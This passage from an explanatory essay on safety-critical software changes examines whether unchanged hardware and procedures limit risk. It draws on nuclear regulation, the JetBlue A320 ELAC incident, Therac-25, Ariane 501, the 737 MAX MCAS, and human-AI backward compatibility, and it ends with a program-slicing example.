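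This reasoning depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000, which is hard to establish for real software. EPRI accepts this, but it also criticises the NRC's traditional method because it treats a shared failure as either certain or impossible. Assuming the failure is certain can lead a plant to install a backup system for a very rare accident, such as a large pipe break. EPRI warns that the backup might increase overall risk by adding new ways to fail. It recommends rough estimates based on much the same factors as NEI's qualitative assessment.

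Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, added shared software failures to fault trees for a reactor's protection systems. They estimated that a digital design would reduce the chance of the shutdown system failing from about 4.3 to 1.3 in a million. For the system that starts emergency equipment, the estimate fell from 6.4 to 0.26 in 10,000, and shared software failures had little effect on the result.

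These figures suggest that a digital system can be safer overall even if it adds a new way to fail. But they are weak evidence about software in particular. The digital version of the emergency system had four redundant divisions, while the older one had two, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra redundancy. Also, where there is little test or operating data, the researchers estimate software failures from the mistakes people are likely to make during development, which gives only a rough figure.

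Estimates like these may soon matter more, because in 2026 the NRC proposed allowing licensees to use numerical risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions. It also asked whether this would work for facilities with digital systems. *Risk-Informing 10 CFR 50.59 and Allowing Flexibility for Changes to Methods*, a meeting notice from TRTR, an association of research reactors, describes this proposal and another about methods of analysis. As described there, neither would change the tests for a different type of accident or a different result. If the NRC adopts the proposals, it will matter even more whether a shared failure counts as new or only as more likely.

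### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers specified, because of the way the parts interact.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought that the spacecraft's sensors had most likely registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a touchdown, and that the software had then shut down the engines while the lander was still above the surface. The legs, sensors and software had all done what their designers expected, but the designers had not properly accounted for how the parts would interact. Other accidents involve both a failure and an interaction. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, a faulty sensor reading activated software that then worked as designed.

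Leveson concludes that making each part more reliable does not necessarily make a system safe. If software's instructions are wrong for the situation, it will carry them out reliably and cause harm. She recommends treating safety as a problem of control, in which engineers ask which limits a system must stay within and how its controllers could let it go outside them.

Her method for doing this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Applied to the tank, it would have four steps:

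1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a heater running in an empty tank.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the plant, including the commands the software sends and the information it receives.
3. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon. They might find that it is dangerous to open the drain valve while the heater is on.
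4. They look for reasons why this might happen. For example, the old software might always have switched the heater off before draining the tank, and a programmer might have changed the order to save time.

A fault tree could include the same accident, but only if someone had already thought of the fire as an event to investigate. An analyst looking only for broken parts could easily miss it, because the valve, the heater and the cut-out all work as designed.

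*Draft Research Information Letter 1101* (RIL-1101, 2014), which the NRC prepared for its licensing staff, supports much of Leveson's diagnosis. It warns that unwanted interactions and side effects are becoming significant contributors to hazards in digital systems. It says fault trees and failure-mode tables are ineffective when the causes are spread throughout a system's engineering, including misunderstandings between teams and errors in dividing safety functions among systems. RIL-1101 gives reviewers examples of such problems and conditions that would make each one less likely to cause harm. It covers changes to a module in an existing system as well as new designs.

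The main reply to Leveson is that STPA cannot guarantee that analysts will find every hazard either. It prompts them to examine each command in their diagram, but they may leave out a command, a source of information or a connection between two systems, or fail to imagine when a command would be dangerous. RIL-1101 expects an analysis to identify all the hazards that could degrade a safety function, yet it also says that the causes are often hard to find. STPA may be better than a fault tree at finding interactions, but the tank owner still cannot justifiably claim to have found them all.

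STPA also does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot show on its own whether a newly discovered accident is likely enough to count under section 50.59. Bao and colleagues combine it with fault trees partly for this reason. They look for failures in the interactions between digital components and then estimate how likely those failures are. The estimates can help an engineer decide which known problems matter most, but they leave out any interaction the analysts missed.

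## Whether unchanged hardware limits what software can cause

The tank owner's first premise combined a claim about what the equipment can physically do with a claim that the safety analysis has covered it. The physical claim is hard to dispute, but it supports the owner's conclusion only if the analysis covered enough of what the equipment can do.

### The premise in terms of states

A state describes the system at one moment, such as "tank half full, pump on, heater off". Four sets of states matter here:

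- **H**, the states the hardware allows, whatever the software commands
- **R**, the reachable states, which the system can enter under a given software version, environment and set of users
- **D**, the dangerous states
- **A**, the states the safety analysis has covered

The owner wants to claim that analysts have already covered every state that is both reachable and dangerous. With ∩ for "in both sets" and ⊆ for "lies inside", the claim is:

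R ∩ D ⊆ A

A new software version replaces R with a different set, R′. If the equipment is the same, the owner knows that:

R′ ⊆ H

This is true but says nothing about A. To conclude that R′ ∩ D ⊆ A from the hardware alone, the owner also needs to know that:

H ∩ D ⊆ A

If the analysis covered every dangerous state the hardware allows, including those the old software never entered, no new version can cause an unanalysed accident. Otherwise, someone has to find the states that are in R′ but not in R and check whether any are dangerous.

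Analysts have a good reason not to cover all of H. Twenty devices that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, even before counting levels, temperatures or timing. Ignoring combinations that the software never produces saves a lot of work, and it is safe until the software changes. Bounding also lets them cover many milder states with one severe case.

The set A also needs a strict definition. Analysts often accept a dangerous state because they expect something to prevent it or make it very rare. If new software removes that reason, the state may still appear in the analysis, but the analysis no longer usefully covers it.

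### Heating the tank before filling it

Suppose the old program always filled the tank before switching on the heater. A programmer saves time by reversing the order, so the heater is already hot when the liquid arrives. Normally the pump starts a few seconds later and nothing goes wrong. But if the supply line is empty, the pump moves only air and the heater runs dry. The cut-out doesn't trip, because its probe now hangs in cool air some distance from the heater, and the heater eventually sets fire to the tank's insulation.

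The table shows the twelve combinations of level, pump and heater, leaving out the drain valve and the liquid's temperature.

| Level | Both off | Pump only | Heater only | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Safe | Safe | Fire, not analysed | Fire, not analysed |
| Part full | Safe | Safe | Safe while the cut-out works | Safe while the cut-out works |
| Full | Safe | Overflow, analysed | Safe while the cut-out works | Overflow, analysed |

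The hardware allows all twelve states. The old program could enter only ten, because it never switched the heater on in an empty tank. The new program can also enter the other two, which are both dangerous. The owner was right that the equipment had gained no new abilities, but wrong that no new type of accident was possible.

The owner might fairly reply that a dry heater is a well-known danger and that competent analysts would have listed it. If they had, the premise would have held for this change, but because the analysts had looked beyond what the old program did. The owner cannot tell whether they did so just by checking that the pump and heater are the same.

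### The pitch-down of JetBlue flight 1230

Real cases are less clear-cut. The most prominent recent case involves the Airbus A320, whose computers translate pilot or autopilot commands into movements of the control surfaces.

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the other 102 people were unhurt, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) narrative in NTSB Reports' *Gulf Of America, GM*, a page on an independent website. The crew diverted to Tampa.

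France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, summarises preliminary information from the United States in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and it probably happened while control was switching from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers help control the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. In its report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause. The airline replaced that computer.

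Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines that it had found a weakness in L104, a version of the computer's software. The alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), warned that solar flares could affect ELAC B hardware running this version. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return affected aircraft to the earlier version, L103+, before their next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made this mandatory the same day.

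The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. Fewer than 100 were still out of service by 1 December, according to *Single Event Upset* by SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, but the agency estimated that only about 550 might need work, at three hours of labour, or $255, per aircraft. A later EASA directive (2026) still classes L104 as affected but allows airlines to fit newer, Airbus-approved versions of the computer.

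L104 was meant to make flying safer. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes it as an update to protect against loss of control in flight, and Airbus lists it as part of the "Safety Beyond Standard" programme.

### How software can make an aircraft more vulnerable to radiation

Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* how a software update can make radiation more dangerous, even though radiation acts on hardware. He has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years.

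A single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset. For example, a computer might store the number 100 as 01100100. If a particle flips the first bit, the number becomes 228. The chip is undamaged, but the program uses the wrong number.

Radiation-resistant chips are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power, so airliners do not use them. Airliners typically have error-correcting memory, but it does not protect data inside the processor. The main defence is redundancy. If three channels do the same calculation and one gets a different answer, the other two outvote it.

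Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels helped write the program that raises and lowers the landing gear of the Airbus A380. He and his colleagues kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the others.

Radiation therefore adds states to R that the program would never enter by itself, and good checks remove many of them or end them quickly. Two software versions on the same computer, in the same radiation, can have different reachable states. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that it lacked enough protection in the software, but he makes clear that this is a guess.

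### What investigators have found and what they suspect

Investigators know that the aircraft pitched down without a command, that people were hurt, and roughly how long the pitch-down lasted, but they have not shown why it happened.

Airbus states in its alert that the investigation identified a vulnerability in L104. The NTSB is more cautious in its narrative, calling a concern about the design of the ELAC software a "possible contributing factor", and the FAA says the same of a malfunction in the computer. These positions are compatible, because L104 could have a weakness that did not cause this incident.

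According to SIDC, Airbus reached its view by elimination. Its engineers tried different scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except an upset caused by radiation. This is useful evidence, but testing this way cannot rule out a cause that nobody thought to try.

The source of the radiation is also in dispute. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), from the Asia-Pacific office of the UN's aviation agency, reports elevated solar radiation during the incident. SIDC concludes that a cosmic ray from beyond the solar system is more likely, because the sun was not producing a burst of high-energy protons in late October. SIDC's account is more convincing, since ICAO gives no measurements. The source matters because ICAO recommends that states make more use of space-weather warnings, and these would do little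 against cosmic rays, which reach aircraft all the time.

Even the type of particle may be uncertain. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) questions the common view that neutrons cause most upsets at altitude. He had once traced the claim through a chain of citations to a single experiment, whose main result did not seem to fit it. But he was writing from memory about work done decades earlier, and warned readers not to rely on his account too heavily.

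Daniels wrote in May 2026 that the NTSB was still investigating and that Airbus had released no further information. The narrative on NTSB Reports also describes the investigation as ongoing and gives no probable cause. Until the NTSB publishes one, L104's role in the incident remains a well-supported suspicion.

### Whether only the software was different

Ladkin also doubted that L103+ and L104 differed only in software, because EASA had told airlines to "replace or modify" the computer, which seemed an odd way to describe reinstalling a program. He suggested that the hardware that came with L104 might be more sensitive to radiation, or that L104 might respond to certain combinations of data that L103+ ignored, so that a flipped bit could trigger a movement of the elevators. The second possibility would illustrate the weakness in the first premise, because the sensors and controls would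 be the same and only the program's response to them would differ.

Airbus's instructions favour the second explanation, at least for some aircraft. A mechanic can load L103+ onto the existing computer if both the computer and the aircraft support this. Otherwise, the mechanic has to replace the computer with one that already has L103+. Airbus would be unlikely to accept a software upload as a fix if it thought the fault lay only in the hardware. But the instructions do not show whether the computers that mechanics cannot update on board differ in some further way.

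The hardware also matters. Airbus says that L104 is a problem only on the ELAC B, and that none of the software for another model, the ELAC E, has this weakness. The first version of the alert covers older A320s only if they have the upturned wingtips called sharklets, or if airlines have enabled a function that reduces the load on the wings. The weakness seems to depend on the combination of computer, program and airframe, so an engineer who studied only one of these might miss it.

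If the suspicion about L104 is right, new software made an unchanged aircraft more dangerous, but it probably did not create a new type of accident. Engineers already knew from Qantas flight 72 that a computer could wrongly push the nose down. In 2008, that aircraft, an Airbus A330, pitched down so violently that more than 100 people were injured. The cause was different from the one suspected with L104. Australian investigators found that a faulty sensor unit had sent brief spikes of wrong data, and a limitation in the flight control software let them trigger a dive.

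An analyst could therefore have said, correctly, that L104 created no new outcome, but this would not have made it safe to fly. SIDC reports that the original certification had not fully considered this vulnerability, which suggests that engineers had underestimated one way the elevators could move without a command. By the stricter definition of A, they had not covered it.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

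The Therac-25 is an example of the harm that can result when software replaces a physical safeguard. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made this radiation therapy machine in the 1980s. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, and at least three of them died as a result. Leveson and the computer scientist Clark Turner published the best-known account of the accidents in 1993.

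The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into position. The main danger was that the strong beam might reach the patient without the target in the way. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied instead on software, some of which came from earlier machines.

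In 1983, AECL's engineers analysed the machine's safety using a fault tree. They assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors, and left any that remained out of the analysis. They did include computer errors caused by broken parts or by random disturbances, such as alpha particles flipping bits.

One of those bugs depended on how fast the operator typed. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake, then corrected the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished the correction within that time, part of the program did not register it. The machine then fired the strong beam with the turntable in the position for electrons. Two patients at the clinic died after such accidents.

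A physicist in Chicago later found the same bug in the Therac-20. When students there entered unusual sequences of commands, the machine blew fuses, but its protective circuits stopped the beam and nobody was hurt. This is close to a direct comparison of the same fault with and without an interlock. Although the two machines differed in other ways, it is strong evidence that a physical safeguard can make a dangerous software fault harmless. It also shows that such a safeguard can hide the fault for years, so a good record on the old machine was weak evidence of how the software would behave without it.

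The Therac-25 was a new machine, so it is not a counterexample to an argument about software-only changes. AECL had enlarged H by removing interlocks. But AECL's analysis contained a mistake that engineers could just as easily make after a software update. The engineers left out programming errors, so they studied only the states the software was supposed to reach, rather than all the states it could reach.

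AECL also acted too confidently on a suspicion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, changed the design and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, but more overdoses followed. Airbus responded more cautiously to the A320 incident by replacing the suspect software with an earlier version, L103+. But if the NTSB finds another cause, going back to L103+ may not have removed it.

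### Ariane 501 and the new flight path

Ariane 501 was lost while running almost the same software as an earlier rocket in new conditions. It was the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. A board of inquiry led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and motion. Engineers had carried this system over from Ariane 4 with very few changes.

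Part of the inertial reference unit's program aligned the system before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off, although this had no purpose on Ariane 5. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as quickly as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup ran the same program and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

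The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail in this way, and they had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, to save processing capacity and because they believed physical limits or large margins would keep the values small enough.

This was much the same reasoning as the tank owner's, that the software would never receive a larger number because the hardware could not produce one. It was correct for Ariane 4. When the program was moved to a rocket with a different flight path, the limit changed, and nobody checked it against the new trajectory.

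Ariane 501 was not a software-only change either, but it is relevant because R depends on the environment as well as the program. If the tank's owner installed the same pump, heater and software in a colder building, the liquid might thicken and flow more slowly, and the heater might run dry until the liquid arrived. An owner who copies a proven program to another plant therefore needs to check which physical limits the program depends on and whether the second plant has them.

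### When the hardware does set the limit

The premise is sound when the equipment itself prevents every dangerous state that the analysis has not covered. Equipment can do this in two main ways.

One is to add an independent interlock, which makes H smaller. Suppose the tank's owner fits a float switch that cuts the heater's power whenever the liquid falls below the heating element. If the switch works, the hardware no longer allows either of the two fire states in the table. A programmer can then change the order of heating and filling without causing that fire.

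The interlock has to respond to the right condition, which the original cut-out did not, and software must not be able to change it. In the FDA's example of a surgical robot that stops when its sensors disagree, the maker could weaken the protection just by changing a threshold in the software. Such a limit is part of the software version, so an engineer should not count it as part of H.

New software can also overwork or wear out an interlock that has not been changed. Suppose the cut-out fails once in 1,000 demands. If the old program let the liquid get too hot once a year, the cut-out would fail to stop it about once in 1,000 years. If the new program lets it get too hot every day, the cut-out would fail about once every three years. A program that switches the heater on and off more often may also wear out its relay sooner. Neither change creates a new kind of accident, but both weaken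 the claim that the plant is as safe as before because its protection is the same.

The other way is to make D smaller by using equipment too weak to do harm. If the heating element could never exceed 90 °C, even in air, and nothing near it could catch fire below 200 °C, running it dry would not start a fire. Similarly, supplying a 100-litre tank from an 80-litre vessel would prevent overflows even if the pump never stopped, unless someone refilled the vessel before the tank was empty.

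This works well for small heaters and pumps, but many machines need a dangerous amount of power to do their job. An aircraft's elevators must be strong enough to pull it out of a dive, and a radiation machine must produce a beam that can destroy a tumour.

Engineers can test the premise for a particular system by assuming that the software always gives the worst possible command and working out what the equipment would do. The tank with its float switch would pass this test for fires, so its owner could rule them out without reading the new program. The A320 would not pass. Airbus says that an elevator movement could overload the structure, so the aircraft's safety depends partly on its software and on the checks between its computers, and engineers have to examine both again when the software changes.

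## Whether unchanged procedures still protect people

When the A320's nose dropped without a command, the autopilot corrected it within about five seconds. In many other systems, a person following a written procedure has to make such corrections. The tank owner's second premise is that this person will keep making them as before because the procedure is the same.

"Procedure" can mean the written procedure, which is the text; the performed procedure, which is what people do; or the assumed procedure, which is what the safety analysts expect them to do and how quickly. By definition, a software-only change does not alter the written procedure. But the safety analysis holds only if the performed procedure is at least as good as the assumed one.

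For that, people must recognise the situation that the page deals with, and the steps must still have the effect they had when someone wrote them down. People must also be quick enough:

recognition time + reaction time < time until harm

### Three updates and one unchanged page

Suppose the tank operator's page includes the line "If the high-level alarm sounds, press the stop button." The tank holds 100 litres and the alarm sounds at 90. The old software ran the pump at 5 litres a minute, so the operator had two minutes to respond.

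A new version of the software also uses the buzzer for reminders to clean a filter. After two weeks of reminders, the operator silences the buzzer without looking at the level.

Another version fills the tank faster. The pump could always deliver 20 litres a minute, but the old software never ran it at that speed. The operator now has 30 seconds to respond to the alarm. If it takes 10 seconds to recognise it and 40 to reach the button, the tank overflows.

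In a third version, the button pauses the pump instead of stopping it until someone restarts it. After five minutes, the software restarts the pump if it still calculates that the tank needs liquid. An operator who presses the button and goes to lunch has followed the written procedure correctly, but the pump may start again while they are away.

None of these updates creates a new accident type, since the analysis already covers overflow. But the analysts expected the operator to prevent most overflows, and that assumption is no longer safe.

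### What MCAS did

The best-documented failure of this premise is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The MAX was not a software-only change from the previous 737. It also had larger engines, a modified structure to carry them, new winglets and computer-controlled spoilers, so the case tests only the second premise of the owner's argument. It is still a close test of that premise, because Boeing relied on an existing checklist to deal with failures of a new software function.

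NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that pilots adjust, or "trim", to keep the aircraft balanced. It worked as follows:

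1. It could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

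The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down, however often the pilots corrected it.

### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, as on a military tanker based on the 767. Flight tests then showed unacceptable handling near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), engineers did this by adding low-speed values to a table in the software. The most MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

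Specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions carried out the review. They found that Boeing had based its safety assessment on revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. The FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The team saw no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C, because Boeing considered high speed the critical case.

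Accounts of the later testing differ. The NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after Boeing decided on the change in March 2016, and that its classification stayed the same. It also reports tests in which MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. But AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, which covers the Indonesian investigation, reports that Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. Neither account describes a test in which a faulty sensor set off both MCAS and the accompanying alarms.

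### Why the existing checklist seemed to be enough

Pilots already had a checklist for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving without a command. To follow it, they hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, switch off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, and trim the aircraft by hand with a wheel.

Boeing reasoned that an MCAS failure would look much like a runaway stabilizer, for which pilots already had a checklist. They would see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. They would counter the movement at once and, if it continued, follow the checklist. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It also judged several activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed the pilots would fully correct each before the next.

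The assumed response time was four seconds, with one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome the movement. With the original limit of 0.6 degrees, MCAS moving at the same rate would have stopped after about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to do anything. With the new limit, it could continue for more than nine seconds, so keeping the movement small now depended mainly on the pilot reacting quickly.

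The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second response time. The FAA wrote that guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. The three-second reaction time dates back to at least 1968. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

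Boeing also removed a description of MCAS from a draft of the pilots' operating manual in early 2016, around the time it extended the function to low speeds. As a result, the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully understand MCAS. Boeing assumed that MAX pilots would have experience of the previous 737, but the first officer on the second flight to crash had gone straight to the MAX.

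### Three flights with a faulty sensor

The first crew to face the problem, on a Lion Air MAX the day before it crashed, survived. One angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After several MCAS activations, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer trim motor. He turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

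The next crew, on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, had the same fault and the same kinds of warning. MCAS first moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds. It later activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each activation with the switches on the control wheel, but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

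On 7 November the FAA ordered a fuller version of the runaway checklist, with a description of the effects of a faulty sensor and an instruction for pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed four months later, killing 157 people. One sensor read 59 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, which the captain only partly corrected. The flight recorder data suggest that after a second activation the crew used the cutout switches, the central step of the checklist. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data also suggest that the stabiliser motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact. The pilots made two brief corrections, MCAS activated once more, and the nose went down.

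The checklist worked for the first crew, but that crew needed several activations to identify the problem, and the Ethiopian crew's experience shows how much the result depends on timing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that the hand wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft goes faster and further out of trim. Boeing assumed the electric switches would be the main way to stop a runaway. Pilots who cut off the motor before using those switches to restore the trim could be left with a wheel that was very hard to turn. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce these forces, and pilots' standard training did not specifically cover how they vary with speed.

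### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB focused on whether pilots would recognise the failure. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement of an MCAS failure, but not the stick shaker or the speed and altitude warnings that a faulty sensor would also set off. On all three flights, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings might affect pilots.

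It made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two would require Boeing and other airliner makers to take every likely warning into account before assuming that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. Another was to alert foreign regulators. Two more called for validated methods of testing such assumptions and for rules requiring those methods. The last two called for standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most, and then for airliners to have these systems.

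The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had reused its assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews would handle a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. A faulty sensor produced misleading warnings on those aircraft, but on the MAX the same failure could also cause MCAS to push the nose down, and nobody had fully reassessed the pilots' workload. The team also noted that the FAA's guidance on which changes are "substantial" concentrated on large structural changes and did not count changes to software or to the crew's role.

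Neither body set out to judge the pilots, and both worked from preliminary accident reports, before Indonesia published its final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), the Indonesian investigators criticised the design and certification of MCAS and also blamed the airline's maintenance and its pilots. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that, in their view, a repair firm had miscalibrated the sensor and a mechanic had missed the fault. The firm said a separate FAA enforcement action did not show it was responsible for the crash.

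These other causes do not make the premise sound, because a procedure is meant to protect people when something else has gone wrong. Both the NTSB and the Indonesian investigators found fault with the assumptions about how crews would respond.

Boeing later produced an integrated safety assessment of the redesigned system, dated August 2020. An independent board accepted it, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). But AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the US Department of Transportation still found a lack of measurable data on human factors, meaning how people interact with the aircraft's systems.

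### What nuclear regulators learned from the crashes

The NRC declined to wait for the 737 investigations before updating its guidance on digital changes, but its staff later studied the investigations' findings in *Boeing 737 Crashes* (2022). They found no significant gaps in the NRC's rules and guidance on digital controls but recommended improvements.

Boeing considered analysing a wrong reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor, but left it out because it thought combinations of failures were worse. The combination it analysed, with one sensor lost and the other wrong, already counted as catastrophic, so Boeing did not update that analysis when it added MCAS. But a single faulty sensor is more likely than two, and it presented pilots with different problems. The NRC staff concluded that any guidance they write on hazard analysis should explain how to decide whether one case really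 bounds another.

The staff also recommended better oversight of digital changes that licensees make under section 50.59 without prior approval, which account for most digital changes at US plants. This may be the most important recommendation for the second premise. NRC guidance already describes integrated system validation, a test in which operators use the equipment and software together to show that the whole system performs as required. This test would show whether people still recognise a problem in time, but the staff acknowledged that changes made without approval may get less scrutiny.

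The finding of no significant gaps deserves some caution. The NRC staff were assessing their own agency, they relied on published reports and did not interview Boeing or the FAA, and they found it hard to compare aircraft systems with nuclear ones in any technical depth. They showed that the NRC has guidance on the relevant topics, but not whether licensees apply it well to each software change.

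### When a better model makes its users worse

Learned components raise a related problem, because people develop habits around a model's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe these habits as a mental model:

m: x → {T, F}

Over many interactions, users build a mental model of which inputs they can trust the system to handle correctly. An accurate mental model can greatly improve how well the person and the system perform together. An update that changes where the system makes mistakes can make that mental model inaccurate.

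Suppose a model in the tank's software classifies each level warning as real or false. The operator's page reads "Check the tank yourself if you doubt the model." The old model classifies 80 of every 100 warnings correctly, and all its mistakes happen when the heater is on and steam interferes with the sensor. The operator has learned to accept the model's output when the heater is off and to check the tank when it is on. A new model classifies 90 of every 100 warnings correctly, but some of its mistakes happen when the heater is off.

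| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the heater off (80 warnings) | 80 | 74 |
| Right with the heater on (20 warnings) | 0 | 16 |
| Right overall | 80 | 90 |
| Right after the operator's usual checks | 100 | 94 |

If the operator's own checks are always right, the operator and the old model together make no mistakes. With the better model, they make six, even though the operator follows the same page just as carefully. All six are what engineers call negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

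The operator may eventually learn the new pattern, and with six mistakes in 80 warnings, that might not take long. But if the model made six mistakes in 80,000 warnings, the operator might not see one for years, and the first could cause an accident. The habit is therefore hardest to correct where mistakes are rare and serious.

A developer can train the new model to stay closer to the old one's behaviour, but the closer it stays, the more accuracy it loses. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) tried to ease this trade-off in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* by adapting the training to individual users. The improvement was about 20 percent on average but as much as 300 percent for certain users. This range suggests that an average across users can hide a serious problem for some of them. Personalised training could complicate a safety case, because operators at the same plant might work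 with different versions of the model.

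## Whether the effects of a change can be confined

The operator could have coped with the new model if someone had known beforehand which warnings it would now get wrong. The tank owner's third premise, that a change affects only what its makers intended, assumes that engineers can identify such effects in advance. They often can for ordinary code, but the methods they use there reveal very little about a change inside a learned component.

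### Tracing a change through written code

Change impact analysis means tracing which functions, tests and safety claims a given change can affect. Suppose part of the tank's control program looks like this and runs ten times a second:

```
1   level = read_level()
2   temp = read_temperature()
3   full = (level >= 80)
4   if full:
5       pump = off
    else:
6       pump = on
7   if full and temp < 60:
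8       heater = on
    else:
9       heater = off
10  display(temp)
```

A programmer who wants a fuller tank changes the 80 in line 3 to 85. An engineer then looks for everything that depends on line 3. A line has a data dependence on another if it uses a value that the other sets. Lines 4 and 7 use "full", so both have a data dependence on line 3. A line has a control dependence on another if the other determines whether it runs. Lines 5 and 6 have a control dependence on line 4, and lines 8 and 9 have one on line 7.

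Following both kinds of dependence forward from line 3 leads to lines 4 to 9, a result engineers call a forward slice. It includes the code that controls the heater, which the programmer may not have considered. With 82 litres of cold liquid in the tank, the old program switches the heater on, but the new one leaves it off.

An engineer can also work backwards from a command that matters for safety. The backward slice for the heater command contains lines 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. A change to line 10 therefore cannot alter that command through the program's own logic, which gives the engineer a reason not to reopen the safety claim about overheated liquid.

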